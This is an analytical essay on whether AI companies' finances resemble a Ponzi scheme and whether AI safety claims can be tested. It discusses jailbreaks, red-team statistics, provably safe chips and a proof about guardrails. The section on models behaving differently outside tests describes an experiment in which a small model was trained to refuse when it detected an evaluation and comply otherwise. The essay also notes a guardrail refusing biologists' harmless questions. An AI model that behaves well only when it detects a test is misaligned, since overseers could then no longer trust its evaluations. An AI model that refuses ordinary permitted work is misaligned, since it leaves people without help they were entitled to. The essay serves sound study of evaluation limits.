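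In *Artificial Intelligence*, a working paper for the Levy Economics Institute, the economist L. Randall Wray (2026) makes the most detailed case that the financing is fragile. Wray describes Nvidia taking OpenAI shares as a way to finance the chips OpenAI needs. Some companies keep debt off their books by having a separate entity borrow the money. Lenders accept AI chips as security for loans, although newer chips may make them obsolete within a few years. The fibre-optic cables were still useful after the dot-com crash, but Wray doubts that much of value will survive an AI crash.

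Wray also cites a 2025 projection that OpenAI's operating expenses would be $26 billion in 2026 and that revenue would cover 47% of them. Actual expenses and revenue are far larger, but the proportion is almost the same. OpenAI spent about $21 billion in the third quarter alone, before share-based pay, and revenue covered 48% of it.

Wray's February claim that nobody believes AI will bring in "massive revenues within the next few years" has held up less well. OpenAI and Anthropic together took in about $27 billion from July to September.

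Wray writes that the evidence "highlights risks but does not prove outright fraud", and that fraud often comes to light only in a crash, when outsiders get to see the books. He is more suspicious of the hype, noting that AI companies' share prices have risen on news that they would borrow and invest more. Those rises are a sign of an excited market, but they would be a sign of fraud only if the companies' announcements were false.

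### Anthropic's accounts

Anthropic is a harder case for the critics, and its finances are much easier to examine because it went public in November 2026. Xinhua's *U.S. AI startup Anthropic floats shares on Nasdaq with record IPO* (2026) reported that the share sale raised $81.34 billion and that the company had lost $104 billion in nine months on revenue of $33.24 billion.

Most of the $104 billion loss is an accounting effect, so it doesn't prove that the business is hopeless. Anthropic had raised money by issuing convertible notes, which are loans that can turn into shares. When investors valued the company more highly, the notes became more valuable too, and Anthropic recorded the increase as a loss.

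The operating figures leave out that effect. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) takes them from the company's amended share filing. Third-quarter revenue was $16.96 billion, about twelve times that of a year earlier. Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million, after a profit of $974 million the quarter before. The company attributed the loss mainly to $5 billion of computing rented at short notice, which costs more, and $2 billion of charges for matching donations. Without the donation charges and share-based pay, its margin was 15%, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026).

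*Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) found that in the first half of the year, Anthropic's operations brought in $3.93 billion more cash than they used.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion on hand. A Ponzi promoter needs new investors' money to pay earlier ones, so he couldn't keep 93% of what he raised.

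Some of the money from the November share sale may well have gone to earlier investors. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) lists existing holders among the sellers, and the company receives nothing from the shares they sell. But anyone who sells shares on a stock exchange gets their money from the buyer, whereas the promoter of a Ponzi scheme pays earlier investors with newer investors' money and tells them it is profit.

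Minsky's category of Ponzi finance is more of a worry. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) describes an arrangement with the chip maker Broadcom in which notes cover Anthropic's chip rent. The 9% interest on the notes compounds instead of falling due in cash. Debt that grows this way doubles in about eight years, and adding unpaid interest to a loan is typical of Ponzi finance. But Minsky's test is whether the borrower could pay out of income. Interest on the full $42 billion would be about $3.8 billion a year, and Anthropic's operations produced slightly more cash than that in six months, so for now it could pay the interest.

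That could change if sales stall, because Anthropic has promised to spend about $895 billion, nearly all of it on computing. This averages $45 billion a year over two decades, against revenue now running at $68 billion a year, but the bills won't arrive evenly and Anthropic can't cancel many of them. According to *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026), it must pay Google, Amazon and Microsoft at least $276 billion for computing capacity whether or not it uses it, though only as they deliver it.

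### Amazon pays Anthropic, and Anthropic pays Amazon

Amazon's dealings with Anthropic are an example of circular financing. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* uses Amazon's reports to show that Amazon first bought $8 billion of convertible notes between 2023 and 2025. Amazon also agreed to lend Anthropic money in stages as Amazon delivers computing capacity to the company. By October 2026, Amazon had invested $18 billion, and Anthropic had committed to spend at least $110 billion on Amazon's cloud service by April 2036, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026).

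Suppose Anthropic spends the whole $18 billion on Amazon's computers. Amazon records $18 billion in sales, but no outside customer has paid anything. Amazon has in effect swapped computing time for a stake in Anthropic. Zitron is right to object to counting those sales as evidence of demand for AI.

However, $18 billion is only about a sixth of $110 billion. Some of the other $92 billion could come from Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, which Fortune (2026) also lists among Anthropic's backers and which have their own reasons to keep AI spending high. But Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 was nearly twice everything Amazon had invested. So the circular money can't account for most of the demand unless the revenue is circular too.

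Outsiders can't fully rule out fake sales. Cloud marketplaces, the online stores through which companies such as Amazon resell other firms' software, accounted for 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026. The final buyer in a sale through Amazon may be a bank or a hospital rather than Amazon itself, but it is harder to identify than in a direct sale. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compared Anthropic's prospectus with its partners' filings and counted 18 relationships, only four of which are named on both sides. Amazon's and Anthropic's valuations of the same notes also differ by $15.7 billion. These are good reasons to want better disclosure, but they aren't evidence of fake sales.

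Suppliers in other industries also finance their customers. Car makers lend people money to buy cars, and the buyers drive them. The risk is that the customer can't repay. If Anthropic failed, Amazon could lose its investment, its loans and a very large customer at once.

### Whether customers pay enough

The best reply to all these comparisons is that outside customers pay to use AI. Pyramid and Ponzi schemes have no such customers. In September 2026, Anthropic had more than 11,900 customers worth over $100,000 a year each, up from 950 a year earlier. About 250 of them were worth over $10 million a year. Existing customers had also increased their spending roughly ninefold in a year.

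Critics answer that customers will queue for anything at a low enough price. If a shop sells $20 notes for $10, the queue outside doesn't show that it has a good business. Zitron says that subscribers who pay $20 to $40 a month receive between $400 and $14,000 worth of computing. It isn't clear that these figures measure the seller's cost. If they use list prices, the true cost is lower. The heaviest users are also unlikely to be typical.

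The company-wide figures are more informative. Anthropic spent about twice its revenue on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2025, but only 55% of its revenue a year later, according to *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026). So its customers as a group now pay for the computing, even if some subscribers use more than they pay for. OpenAI's customers don't cover its total costs. But those costs include developing future models as well as running current ones, so the total loss doesn't show whether a typical subscription pays for itself.

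Demand could still fall. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) cited a survey of nearly 1,000 companies in which the consultancy Bain concluded that "the value didn't arrive" after firms invested in AI. OpenAI's chief executive, Altman, called worries about cost "the most fair criticism of AI so far". Some customers are probably start-ups spending their investors' money. Wray reports that 64% of venture investment in 2025 went to AI start-ups, and many of them would stop buying if they lost that funding. How much demand lasts will depend largely on whether AI does useful work.

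### A bad investment or a scam

Before the share sale, Tully reported an expected value for Anthropic of $1.8 trillion to $2 trillion. That is 26 to 30 times its current annual rate of revenue, so buyers are betting on a lot of growth. If the growth doesn't come, they will have invested badly. To call it a scam, they would have to show that Anthropic lied to them or hid something important, but Anthropic disclosed its losses and its enormous commitments in the prospectus.

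The most suspicious item in OpenAI's finances is a gap between two revenue figures. In October 2026 OpenAI reported annualised revenue, an estimate of a year's sales at the current pace, of about $50 billion. Landymore notes that this was $20 billion less than it had told investors a month earlier. Third-quarter revenue was $10 billion, which works out at $40 billion a year. A fast-growing company could plausibly have reached $50 billion by October, but the earlier figure of $70 billion is hard to explain. OpenAI may have calculated it differently. If OpenAI knew the higher figure was wrong and investors relied on it, that would be much closer to fraud than anything in the pyramid comparison.

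Neither verdict settles whether guardrails work. A crash in AI shares wouldn't immediately weaken a classifier, but the classifier might get worse over the following months, because a company short of cash might cut red-teaming and account monitoring or rush out a model to impress investors. A financial crisis would therefore be a good reason to test the guardrails again.

Proof that a company's executives had lied to investors would be a good reason to stop trusting the safety figures the company measures itself. It would matter much less for results from outsiders such as the UK AI Security Institute.

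## Whether the claim that an AI is safe can be tested

Outsiders such as the UK AI Security Institute can check a safety claim only if some result would count against it. The philosopher Karl Popper called a claim falsifiable if some possible observation would show it to be false, and he thought scientific theories had to meet this standard. "All swans are white" is falsifiable because one black swan would refute it. But nobody can prove it by looking at white swans, since the next one might be black.

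The claim "no prompt will get this chatbot to explain how to make a nerve agent" has the same asymmetry. One prompt that extracts the recipe refutes it, but a million failed prompts don't prove it, because the next one might work and, as Vassilev argued, nobody can try them all. So the claim is falsifiable but not verifiable. That doesn't discredit it, since the same is true of the laws of physics. A company that makes such a claim risks being proved wrong by any user.

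One working prompt would prove the opposite claim, that "some prompt will extract the recipe", but no number of failed attempts would disprove it. The claim is probably true of most models, as Anthropic has conceded, so it is more useful to ask how often a guardrail fails, for whom, and how badly.

Even refuting a safety claim requires agreement on what counts as a failure. Anthropic and the researcher who said Fable 5's guardrails had been bypassed could have settled their dispute more easily if they had agreed beforehand on what counted as a forbidden answer.

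### Whether a guardrail is needed

The Microsoft researcher Cormac Herley (2016) applied the same asymmetry to computer security in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*. A break-in shows that a system is insecure, but no observation can show that it is secure, because a system that no one has broken into yet may still be broken into later.

Herley concluded from this that no observation can refute advice such as "you need a long password". The advice implies that every account with a short password is insecure. To refute it, someone would have to find an account that has a short password and is secure, but nobody can ever observe that an account is secure. Herley had used a six-letter password at a major online shop for fifteen years without trouble, and even that doesn't refute the advice, because a thief might guess the password tomorrow.

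The claim that a measure is enough is much easier to refute than the claim that it is necessary. One correctly guessed long password disproves the claim that long passwords are enough to stop guessing. But when people find a measure that seems to be enough and start calling it necessary, no evidence can correct them.

A more modest claim, that a measure improves security, can be just as hard to disprove. If people who use the measure suffer as many break-ins as people who don't, its defenders can say that it is a backup that hasn't been needed yet, or that attackers currently prefer an easier route. They can also say that the attack hits only one user in a million each year, in which case a fair comparison would require watching millions of users for several years.

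Suppose a company says it needs its biology classifier to stop terrorists from making a pathogen. If it keeps the classifier and no attack happens, it can credit the classifier. If it removes the classifier and no attack happens, it can say the terrorists haven't tried yet. The company's claim may well be true, but the absence of attacks can't disprove it.

Herley worries that this works like a ratchet, since a new attack can justify adding a measure but nothing can justify removing one. He points out that someone who followed the advice to use a different random password for each of 100 accounts would have to memorize the equivalent of the first 1,362 digits of pi. With AI guardrails, much of the burden falls on people such as the biologists whose harmless questions Fable 5 refused to answer. Guardrails can still be loosened, because people can notice false refusals and complain about them,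 and Anthropic did loosen its biology filters two months after launch. But a guardrail that places a heavy burden on users might still be necessary.

His remedy is to state the conditions under which a measure should make a visible difference, and to accept that the measure doesn't help under those conditions if no difference appears. Anthropic's test of its first classifiers fits this description fairly well. If the machine-written attacks had succeeded as often with the classifiers as without them, the claim that the classifiers stop such attacks would have been false. The test can't show whether a real poisoner would have attacked. "A sufficiently motivated attacker" wouldn't work as a condition, because a defender could always say that past attackers weren't motivated enough.

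If an unfalsifiable claim is wrong, nobody will find out, but that doesn't necessarily make it a scam. Much password advice fails Popper's test, and the people who give it presumably mean well. In *Science, Security, and the Elusive Goal of Security as a Scientific Pursuit*, a later review of the field, Herley and van Oorschot found little clarity about what "scientific" means in security research.

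### How a company can make its claim untestable

Suppose a company claims, "Our chatbot won't explain how to make nerve agents." Anyone could refute this claim as stated, but the company can protect it from refutation in several ways.

A company can word its safety claim vaguely. If it promises "strong protections against chemical misuse", a critic who extracts one recipe, or even ten, hasn't contradicted the claim.

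A company can also redefine failure after it happens. If someone extracts a recipe, the company can reply that a step was missing or that the information was already on the internet. Either reply might be fair, but a company that adds these conditions only after a failure can invent a new one each time. In OpenAI's dispute with the Midas Project, OpenAI's framework was ambiguous, so outsiders couldn't tell whether the company's narrower reading was the original meaning or an afterthought.

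A promise about the future can't be proved false if it has no deadline. For example, "We will solve this before our models become dangerous" has no date and no definition of "dangerous". A critic's warning that "a disaster is coming" can't be proved false either until someone says by when. Mechanize's *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* makes a similar complaint about forecasts that AI will kill everyone.

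Finally, the company can keep its tests secret. "We block 99% of attacks in internal testing" is falsifiable in principle, since an employee with access to the results could disprove it if it were false, but customers can't check it. Companies have decent reasons for some secrecy. Published attacks help attackers, and a developer who trains a model on published tests can raise the model's score without making it much safer. But these reasons don't justify keeping the tests from everyone, because a company could show them to an outside examiner without publishing them.

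A vague claim can usually be repaired. *Software Assurance Using Structured Assurance Case Models*, a guide to arguing that software is dependable, defines a claim as a statement that people can evaluate for truth and support with objective evidence. OpenAI's statement that GPT-6 Astra is "significantly more robust than its predecessors" doesn't meet that definition without more detail. A testable version, which OpenAI has not offered, might read like this:

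"In the month after release, an outside tester will pick 3,000 jailbreaks at random from a collection that OpenAI has never seen and try each one on both Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol. Chemists who don't know which model wrote an answer will judge whether it would help someone make a chemical weapon. Astra will give fewer than 30 answers that they judge would help, and fewer than half as many as Sol. The tester will publish both counts whatever they are."

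This claim is much narrower than the original because it leaves out cyberattacks, later versions of Astra, and attackers who think of something new. But a count of 30 would prove it false, and OpenAI couldn't easily explain that away.

*Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026), a protocol for evaluating AI systems, makes a claim of this kind. Before testing how often their evaluator would detect a signal where there wasn't one, its developers decided to tolerate a rate of up to 20%. The evaluator made no such mistakes on 20 components, which put the true rate below 13.9% with 95% confidence, so they declared safety confirmed. They added that this didn't mean the evaluator had "no false positives" or guarantee anything about kinds of component they hadn't tried.

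### "Unfalsifiable" and "shown to fail"

Some critics of AI companies say both that safety claims are unfalsifiable and that jailbreaks have shown them to be false. These charges can't both be true of the same claim, because a claim that a jailbreak has shown to be false is falsifiable.

A critic can consistently say that a claim is impossible to verify and has turned out to be false. Seeing more white swans could never prove that all swans are white, and the discovery of black swans showed that they aren't. A critic can also make the two criticisms of different claims. Suppose a company advertises that its guardrail "prevents" a chatbot from helping poisoners, and after someone breaks it, the company says it only ever meant that the guardrail was "strong". The critic could fairly complain that the jailbreak refuted the first claim and that nothing could refute the second. The complaint would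 be serious if the company kept advertising the first claim to customers. But the critic has to say which claim failed and which can't be tested.

### How much a clean test shows

A claim about a failure rate is easier to support than an absolute claim, and the arithmetic behind Pieces's 300,000 summaries works for any such rate. Suppose a model fails on a share p of some kind of prompt, and testers try n of these prompts independently. The chance that they see no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance drops to 5%:

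(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. After 300 clean trials, the testers can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%, and after 3,000, below about 0.1%. The "95%" means that if the true rate were above the bound, a clean run this long would happen less than one time in twenty.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) uses this kind of reasoning to work out what safety benchmarks can establish. AdvBench, a public benchmark, has 520 prompts. A model that gave no harmful answers to them would probably have a failure rate below about 0.6% on prompts of that kind. At a rate just under that bound, a service that received a million such requests would give almost 6,000 harmful answers.

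Kaur nevertheless rejects the view that safety benchmarks are close to worthless. Suppose someone thinks a model is equally likely to fail on 1% of prompts or on 0.5%. If it gives no harmful answers to the 520 prompts, the probability that its failure rate is 1% drops from 50% to about 7%, so the test is very informative. Even a run with only one harmful answer would be mildly reassuring, because a model with a 1% failure rate would give about five on average. But if the possible failure rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, a run with no harmful answers only lowers the probability of the higher rate from 50% to about 44%.

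A larger benchmark helps only up to a point. Suppose testers can run 100,000 independent prompts and want to tell a failure rate from one half as high. If the higher rate is below about one in 70,000, a run with no failures reduces the odds that the higher rate is the true one by less than half. Kaur doesn't claim to know which dangers are this rare, but recommends that for any that are, the field stop asking for larger benchmarks and require some other kind of evidence.

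### When attackers choose the prompts

The 3/n bound applies to real use only if the testers' prompts resemble the prompts users will send. Attackers don't pick prompts at random. Suppose a guardrail fails on one prompt in a million. A test of 300,000 random prompts has about a 74% chance of finding nothing, and the testers would then report a failure rate below one in 100,000. An attacker who finds a failing prompt can use it again and again, so the failure rate may be close to 100% for that attacker and, if the attacker posts the prompt online, for everyone who reads the post.

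A random sample of ordinary prompts could easily have missed every universal jailbreak that the UK AI Security Institute found in GPT-5.6.

The bound also fails if the trials aren't independent. Three thousand rewordings of one question may be little better than a single trial, because a guardrail that blocks one will probably block the rest.

Testers can partly solve this by counting attackers instead of prompts. If 50 red teams each spend a week on a guardrail and none of them breaks it, the same formula puts the success rate of such teams below about 6%. This is a much better guide to what an attacker could do. But it holds only if real attackers are like those teams, and next year's attackers may know a trick that none of this year's teams thought of.

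The quality of the teams matters more than the number of attempts. Kaur gives the example of a red team that would break 90% of unsafe systems but only 10% of safe ones. If this team fails to break a system, the odds that the system is unsafe fall to a ninth of what they were. An ordinary benchmark would need about 4,400 prompts to shift the odds as much, if unsafe systems failed on 0.1% of prompts and safe ones on 0.05%. If a team would break 90% of both safe and unsafe systems, its failure is no evidence that a system is safe. The figures are invented, but they show why an attack success rate is hard to interpret without knowing how the same attackers do against other systems.

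### When the model behaves differently outside the test

If an AI model can behave differently when nobody is testing it, repeating the same kind of test won't show how it behaves the rest of the time. Similarly, drivers often slow down for speed cameras, so more readings from the same camera won't show how fast they drive elsewhere.

In *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals*, an opinion article for Scientific American, the philosopher Marcus Arvan (2025) argued that no test can show that an AI is safe. Users can put a model into a practically unlimited number of situations, and testers see only a few of them. Some of the most important are too dangerous to try, such as giving a model real power over humanity. He compared two rules that a model might have learned. One is to tell humans the truth. The other is to tell the truth until it gains power over humanity at midnight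 on 1 January 2026, and then lie to achieve its goals. A model would behave the same way under either rule before that date, so no earlier test could show which one it had learned.

The date has now passed, but this doesn't refute him. No AI gained power over humanity that night, so a model with the second rule would have kept telling the truth.

Arvan adapts a puzzle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Call an emerald "grue" if it is green and someone examines it before 2030, or if it is blue and nobody does. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the same emeralds seem to support both the prediction that those first examined after 2030 will be green and the prediction that they will be blue. Arvan thinks studying a model's internal workings doesn't solve the problem either, because researchers can only study them in the situations they have tried.

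Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, turned this sort of worry into a theorem. It assumes that testers see the model in only a limited set of situations, that the model can respond to clues that it is in a test, and that two possible models act identically in the tested situations but differently elsewhere. Under these assumptions, no test result can favour one model over the other, because every result is equally likely under both.

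The proof is short because it assumes that two models act identically in a test, which already implies that the test can't tell them apart. It is much less clear whether AI companies are likely to produce a model that acts well in tests and badly elsewhere.

Santos-Grueiro illustrated the danger with a simulation in which an agent had to cross a grid containing lava. During testing, blue tiles always marked the safe bridge, but in use they appeared only half the time. A cautious agent avoided the lava everywhere. A switching agent took the safe path when it detected enough blue tiles and a risky shortcut when it didn't. Over 100,000 test runs each, the cautious agent failed 0.009% of the time and the switching agent 0.008%. In use, those rates rose to 0.024% and 48%. The usual 95% upper bound, calculated from the switching agent's test results, would have been about 0.014%, more than 3,000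 times lower than its failure rate in use.

One objection is that training favours simple behaviour, so a model is unlikely to learn a complicated rule with a hidden switch. To answer it, Santos-Grueiro trained Llama-3.2-3B, a small language model from Meta, on about 1,500 examples to output the label "refuse" when the system message indicated an evaluation and "comply" when it indicated ordinary use. On new prompts, the model chose the intended label every time.

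This shows that even a small model can easily learn a switch, but not that ordinary training produces one, because the researcher put this one there on purpose. The switch was also fragile. When Santos-Grueiro reworded the system messages, the model gave the intended label in only 15.9% of 2,880 cases, and in most of the others it gave no valid label. He takes this as further evidence that a standard test reveals little about a model. But it also suggests that testers could catch crude switches by rewording the clues and seeing whether the behaviour changes.

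The same paper contains a more hopeful result. A model can only behave differently in tests to the extent that it can tell when it is in one. Let I be the amount of information (in natural units) that the model has about whether it is in a test. Let V be the largest possible difference between the probability that it does something in a test and the probability that it does the same thing in use. Then

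V ≤ √(2I).

Suppose tests and real use are equally common, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time, and a model can tell which one it is in 60% of the time. Its failure rate could then differ between tests and real use by at most 20 percentage points. That is still a large gap, but testers can shrink it by making their tests look more like real use, and if the model can't tell the two apart at all, its behaviour can't depend on whether it is being tested.

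Santos-Grueiro also suggests looking inside the model, since two models that give the same answers may compute them differently. He doesn't claim that current methods can guarantee anything. There are also broader impossibility theorems, such as those in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026), but they leave open the possibility of checking one fixed system at one moment.

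### The same problem with people

The obvious reply to Arvan is that his argument applies to everything people learn from experience. A babysitter who has been kind for ten years might be following the rule "be kind until next Tuesday". All the evidence so far fits that rule, yet parents still reasonably leave their children with the babysitter.

If Arvan's argument defeats safety testing, it also defeats his own proposal. He wants society to control AI in the way it controls people, with police, military and social practices that reward good behaviour and deter bad behaviour. But the evidence that deterrence works is also limited to the past, and a model that has responded to deterrence so far might stop.

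He also stresses that infinitely many misaligned goals fit any set of test results. That is true, but it doesn't make misalignment likely, just as the infinitely many moments at which gravity could reverse don't make a reversal likely.

Goodman's puzzle is difficult because simplicity seems to depend on which words one starts with. Most people would say that "green" is a better guess than "grue" because it is simpler, but in a language where "grue" was a basic word, "green" would need the complicated definition. *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's new riddle of induction* (Scorzato, 2025) proposes defining the complexity of a theory's assumptions together with what counts as a direct measurement. On a natural reading of this, "green" wins because someone can check it by looking at the emerald, whereas checking "grue" also requires knowing the date. Philosophers still disagree about how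 to solve the puzzle, but their disagreement doesn't affect how people treat emeralds in practice.

The reply shows that safety tests can provide evidence, but not that this evidence is as good as the evidence about a babysitter. Parents know a lot about people, including what tends to make them turn cruel, and much less about language models. Babysitters also differ from one another, so they are unlikely to all turn cruel at the same time. But every copy of a model has the same hidden flaws, and a company may be running millions of conversations on it at once.

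Training also makes some hidden switches more plausible than others. Developers have no reason to reward a model for planning to lie after a particular midnight, so that rule is about as far-fetched as "grue". But they do reward models for behaving well when a grader is checking, and a model could learn to behave well only then. Testers can check for this by disguising their tests and comparing the results with the model's behavior in ordinary use. A company could also publish how often its model can tell a test from real use, so readers could judge how far to trust its other safety scores.

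## The comparison with perpetual motion

Testing cannot prove that a guardrail is perfect. Some critics go further and argue that nobody could build a perfect one. They compare the attempt to trying to build a perpetual motion machine, which physicists are certain is impossible.

A perpetual motion machine would do useful work forever without fuel. The simplest designs break the law of conservation of energy, because they would have to put out more energy than they take in. A famous design from the twelfth century is a wheel with weights on hinged arms. The arms swing outwards on one side, so each weight there pulls harder, and this is supposed to keep the wheel turning. But that side always has fewer weights on it, so the pulls balance.

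Other designs conserve energy but break the second law of thermodynamics. One example is a ship that draws heat from the sea and turns all of it into motion. The sea holds plenty of energy, but an engine can get work out of heat only by letting some of that heat flow to something colder, and this ship has nothing colder.

These laws let physicists reject a design before they have found the mistake in it. In 1900 Gabriel Lippmann discussed a tiny ratchet that seemed to extract work from the random jostling of molecules. Physicists didn't think it might work, even before Marian Smoluchowski explained in 1912 why it would fail.

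Patent offices are almost as confident. In the UK Intellectual Property Office's *Section 4*, part of its manual for examiners, perpetual motion machines count as having no industrial application because they are "clearly contrary to well-established physical laws". American examiners don't ordinarily ask inventors for a working model, but the USPTO's *608.03 Models, Exhibits, Specimens* makes an exception for perpetual motion. Joseph Newman tried in 1979 to patent a motor that he said produced more power than it used. The patent office refused, Newman went to court, and the court asked the National Bureau of Standards to test the motor. In June 1986 the bureau reported that the output was no greater than the input. (The bureau is now called NIST, and Vassilev works there.)

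A buyer could dismiss guardrails the way they would a perpetual motion machine, without looking at the test results, only if something comparable to a law of physics ruled guardrails out.

### A "perpetual safety machine"

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, compared controlling a superintelligence to building a "perpetual safety machine" in a 2024 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Roman Yampolskiy*). A superintelligence is an AI far more capable than any human.

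*Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of disagreements about AI risk, breaks his argument into premises. AI systems will keep improving and will eventually rewrite their own code, and some people will want to misuse them. Keeping such a system safe permanently would mean writing the most complex software ever without bugs and keeping it that way for a century or more, which nobody has done with any complex software. Mathematical proof can't guarantee this, because a system that rewrites itself can store parts of its code somewhere the proof doesn't cover. If a mistake causes human extinction, nobody will be able to fix the bug and try again.

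Yampolskiy accepts that more work makes AI safer. He told Fridman that formal proofs might get to "99.9" percent, but never to a hundred. A system that makes a billion decisions a second makes about three billion billion in a century, so even if it failed only once in a billion billion decisions, it would probably fail a few times in that century.

The arithmetic is right, but it matters only if one of those failures is a catastrophe. Most software bugs are annoying and fixable. Fridman objected that making a chatbot do something unintended is a long way from hurting billions of people, and Yampolskiy answered that the damage will grow with the system's abilities. That is plausible, but it makes his argument depend on a forecast about future AI, unlike the case against perpetual motion.

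The history of buggy software isn't a law of nature either. Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of Artificial Intelligence*, quotes the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky making this objection. Calling safe AI impossible is a claim about every design anyone will ever think of, so a single counterexample would refute it. Yampolskiy himself says that a simple noughts-and-crosses program is fully controllable. Whatever prevents control must therefore come from complexity or self-modification, and he has to show that no design gets around it. In Info-Tech Research Group's *Our Guest Roman Yampolskiy Discusses*, he put the chances of a perpetual safety machine at "close to zero", whereas physicists put the chances of a perpetual motion machine at zero.

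In *Designing for perpetual control*, Remmelt Ellen tries to supply the missing mechanism. Ellen imagines a "perpetual learning machine", which keeps running by itself and changing in response to the world. A perpetual motion machine loses energy to its surroundings until it stops. Ellen's learning machine wouldn't stop, but interacting with the world would gradually shift its behaviour away from what its designers intended. Ellen thinks any mechanisms engineers added to correct this drift would fail, because the ways the machine could change are too complex to control. If only a tiny fraction of the possible changes are safe, the machine will eventually make an unsafe one.

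Whether disaster is bound to happen eventually depends on how the risk changes over time. If the machine has a 0.1% chance of disaster every year, it has about a 37% chance of lasting a thousand years, and that chance keeps falling towards zero over longer periods. But if the risk starts at 1% and halves every year, the total risk never reaches 2%, however long the machine runs. Nobody knows how to make the risk fall like that, but conservation of energy doesn't forbid it, and Ellen doesn't name another law that does. A reader of the post also pointed out that humanity is a perpetual learning machine by this definition, so the same argument would seem to doom humanity with or without AI.

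Both arguments concern machines that run themselves for a very long time. A company selling a chatbot today can test each new version before releasing it and repair a guardrail after someone breaks it. Yampolskiy draws this distinction when he says the victim of an ordinary hack gets a new password and moves on. His comparison is therefore a serious warning about superintelligence, but it is much weaker when critics apply it to today's guardrails, which people still maintain.

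### Making misbehaviour impossible

The physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro reverse the comparison. In *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), they propose computer chips on which running a forbidden program would be as impossible as perpetual motion.

Under their plan, people would first write an exact specification of what a program must never do. An AI would then write the program and a mathematical proof that it meets the specification. The chip would check the proof, which is much easier than finding it, and would not run any program whose proof was missing or wrong. It wouldn't matter how clever or dishonest the AI was, because even a superintelligence can't prove something false. In his December talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark (2023) contrasted this with guardrails, which only try to prevent harm, and said that "trying is not enough" against a superintelligent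 adversary.

The plan would work well for rules that people can state exactly, such as "nobody gets into this computer without a valid password". A rule against helping poisoners is much harder, because someone would have to define "helping" precisely enough for a proof. If the definition missed a way of helping, the chip would run a program that helped in that way. Tegmark and Omohundro acknowledge that writing specifications is one of the basic challenges. They also expect that the finished programs generally won't be neural networks, the technology behind ChatGPT and Claude, because those are too messy to verify easily. So their proposal is more a way to replace today's chatbots than to guard them.

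The AI researcher Ben Goertzel doubts that even this would give a guarantee. *On Controllability of AI* (2020), another version of Yampolskiy's paper, quotes him as saying that a proof about a real computer depends on current physics, and that physicists sometimes revise their theories. That is true, but it applies equally to the claim that perpetual motion is impossible, and a chip as reliable as the second law of thermodynamics would be reliable enough for most people.

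### Vassilev's proof

Vassilev comes closest to offering a law against perfect guardrails. In May 2026 the magazine *IEEE Security & Privacy* published his proof, which borrows from the logician Kurt Gödel. In 1931 Gödel showed that any consistent set of rules powerful enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable.

The proof starts with a company's policy on what to refuse. Vassilev uses Γ (gamma) for the set of prompts blocked as unacceptable under that policy. He treats guardrails as "checkers", which take a statement and a proposed proof of it, and accept only if the statement is true and the proof works. He first considers an ideal AI system that takes prompts of any length and has unlimited computing power.

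Γ must then be infinite. If it had a longest prompt, an attacker could make a longer one that also belongs to Γ by putting a harmless sentence about the weather in front and telling the model to ignore it.

The next step comes from the mathematician Gregory Chaitin, who in 1974 restated Gödel's theorem in terms of the length of computer programs. A short program can print a million zeros, but most strings of a million random digits have no description much shorter than themselves. Vassilev considers this statement about a prompt x in Γ:

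"Every program that outputs x is longer than n bits."

Only finitely many programs have n bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt. Since Γ is infinite, the statement is true of all but finitely many of its prompts.

A program can search through every prompt in Γ and every possible proof until the checker confirms the statement for some x, and then print that x. The program consists of fixed instructions plus the number n, which takes about log₂ n bits. If n is a million, it takes 20 bits, so with 10,000 bits of fixed instructions the whole program is 10,020 bits long.

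If this program ever printed a prompt x, a program of 10,020 bits would have produced x, even though the checker had just confirmed that no program of a million bits or fewer could. That can't happen if the checker confirms only true statements. So the search never ends, and the checker never confirms the statement for any prompt, even though it is true of almost all of them.

Vassilev concludes that any policy will fail to stop some adversarial prompts. In NIST's announcement, he said there is "no finite set of guardrails that is universally robust against adversarial prompts".

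That conclusion doesn't follow from the proof as he wrote it. The statement the checker can't confirm is about the length of programs, and a guardrail can recognise a request for a nerve agent without determining the shortest program that prints the prompt. The prompts in the proof also come from Γ, so the policy blocks them by definition, and the proof doesn't identify a harmful prompt that gets through.

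Vassilev's theorem also has a simple counterexample. A guardrail that refuses every prompt is finite, and no adversarial prompt can beat it. This guardrail is useless, but a correct theorem would have to exclude it by requiring guardrails to let harmless requests through, and Vassilev's theorem has no such requirement.

Vassilev gives a separate proof for real models, which limit the length of a prompt. This proof has the same gap and a second one. Vassilev allows that the statement about program length may be false for every forbidden prompt, and counts the checker's failure to confirm it as support for the theorem, even though a checker that doesn't confirm a false statement is working properly.

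With a length limit, the number of possible prompts is finite, so in principle a table could list the right verdict on each one, but it would be too large to build. Models read text in fragments called tokens, and with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens there are 10⁵⁰⁰ possible prompts that are 100 tokens long. This is a strong practical reason to expect gaps in any guardrail, but it is unrelated to Gödel's theorems.

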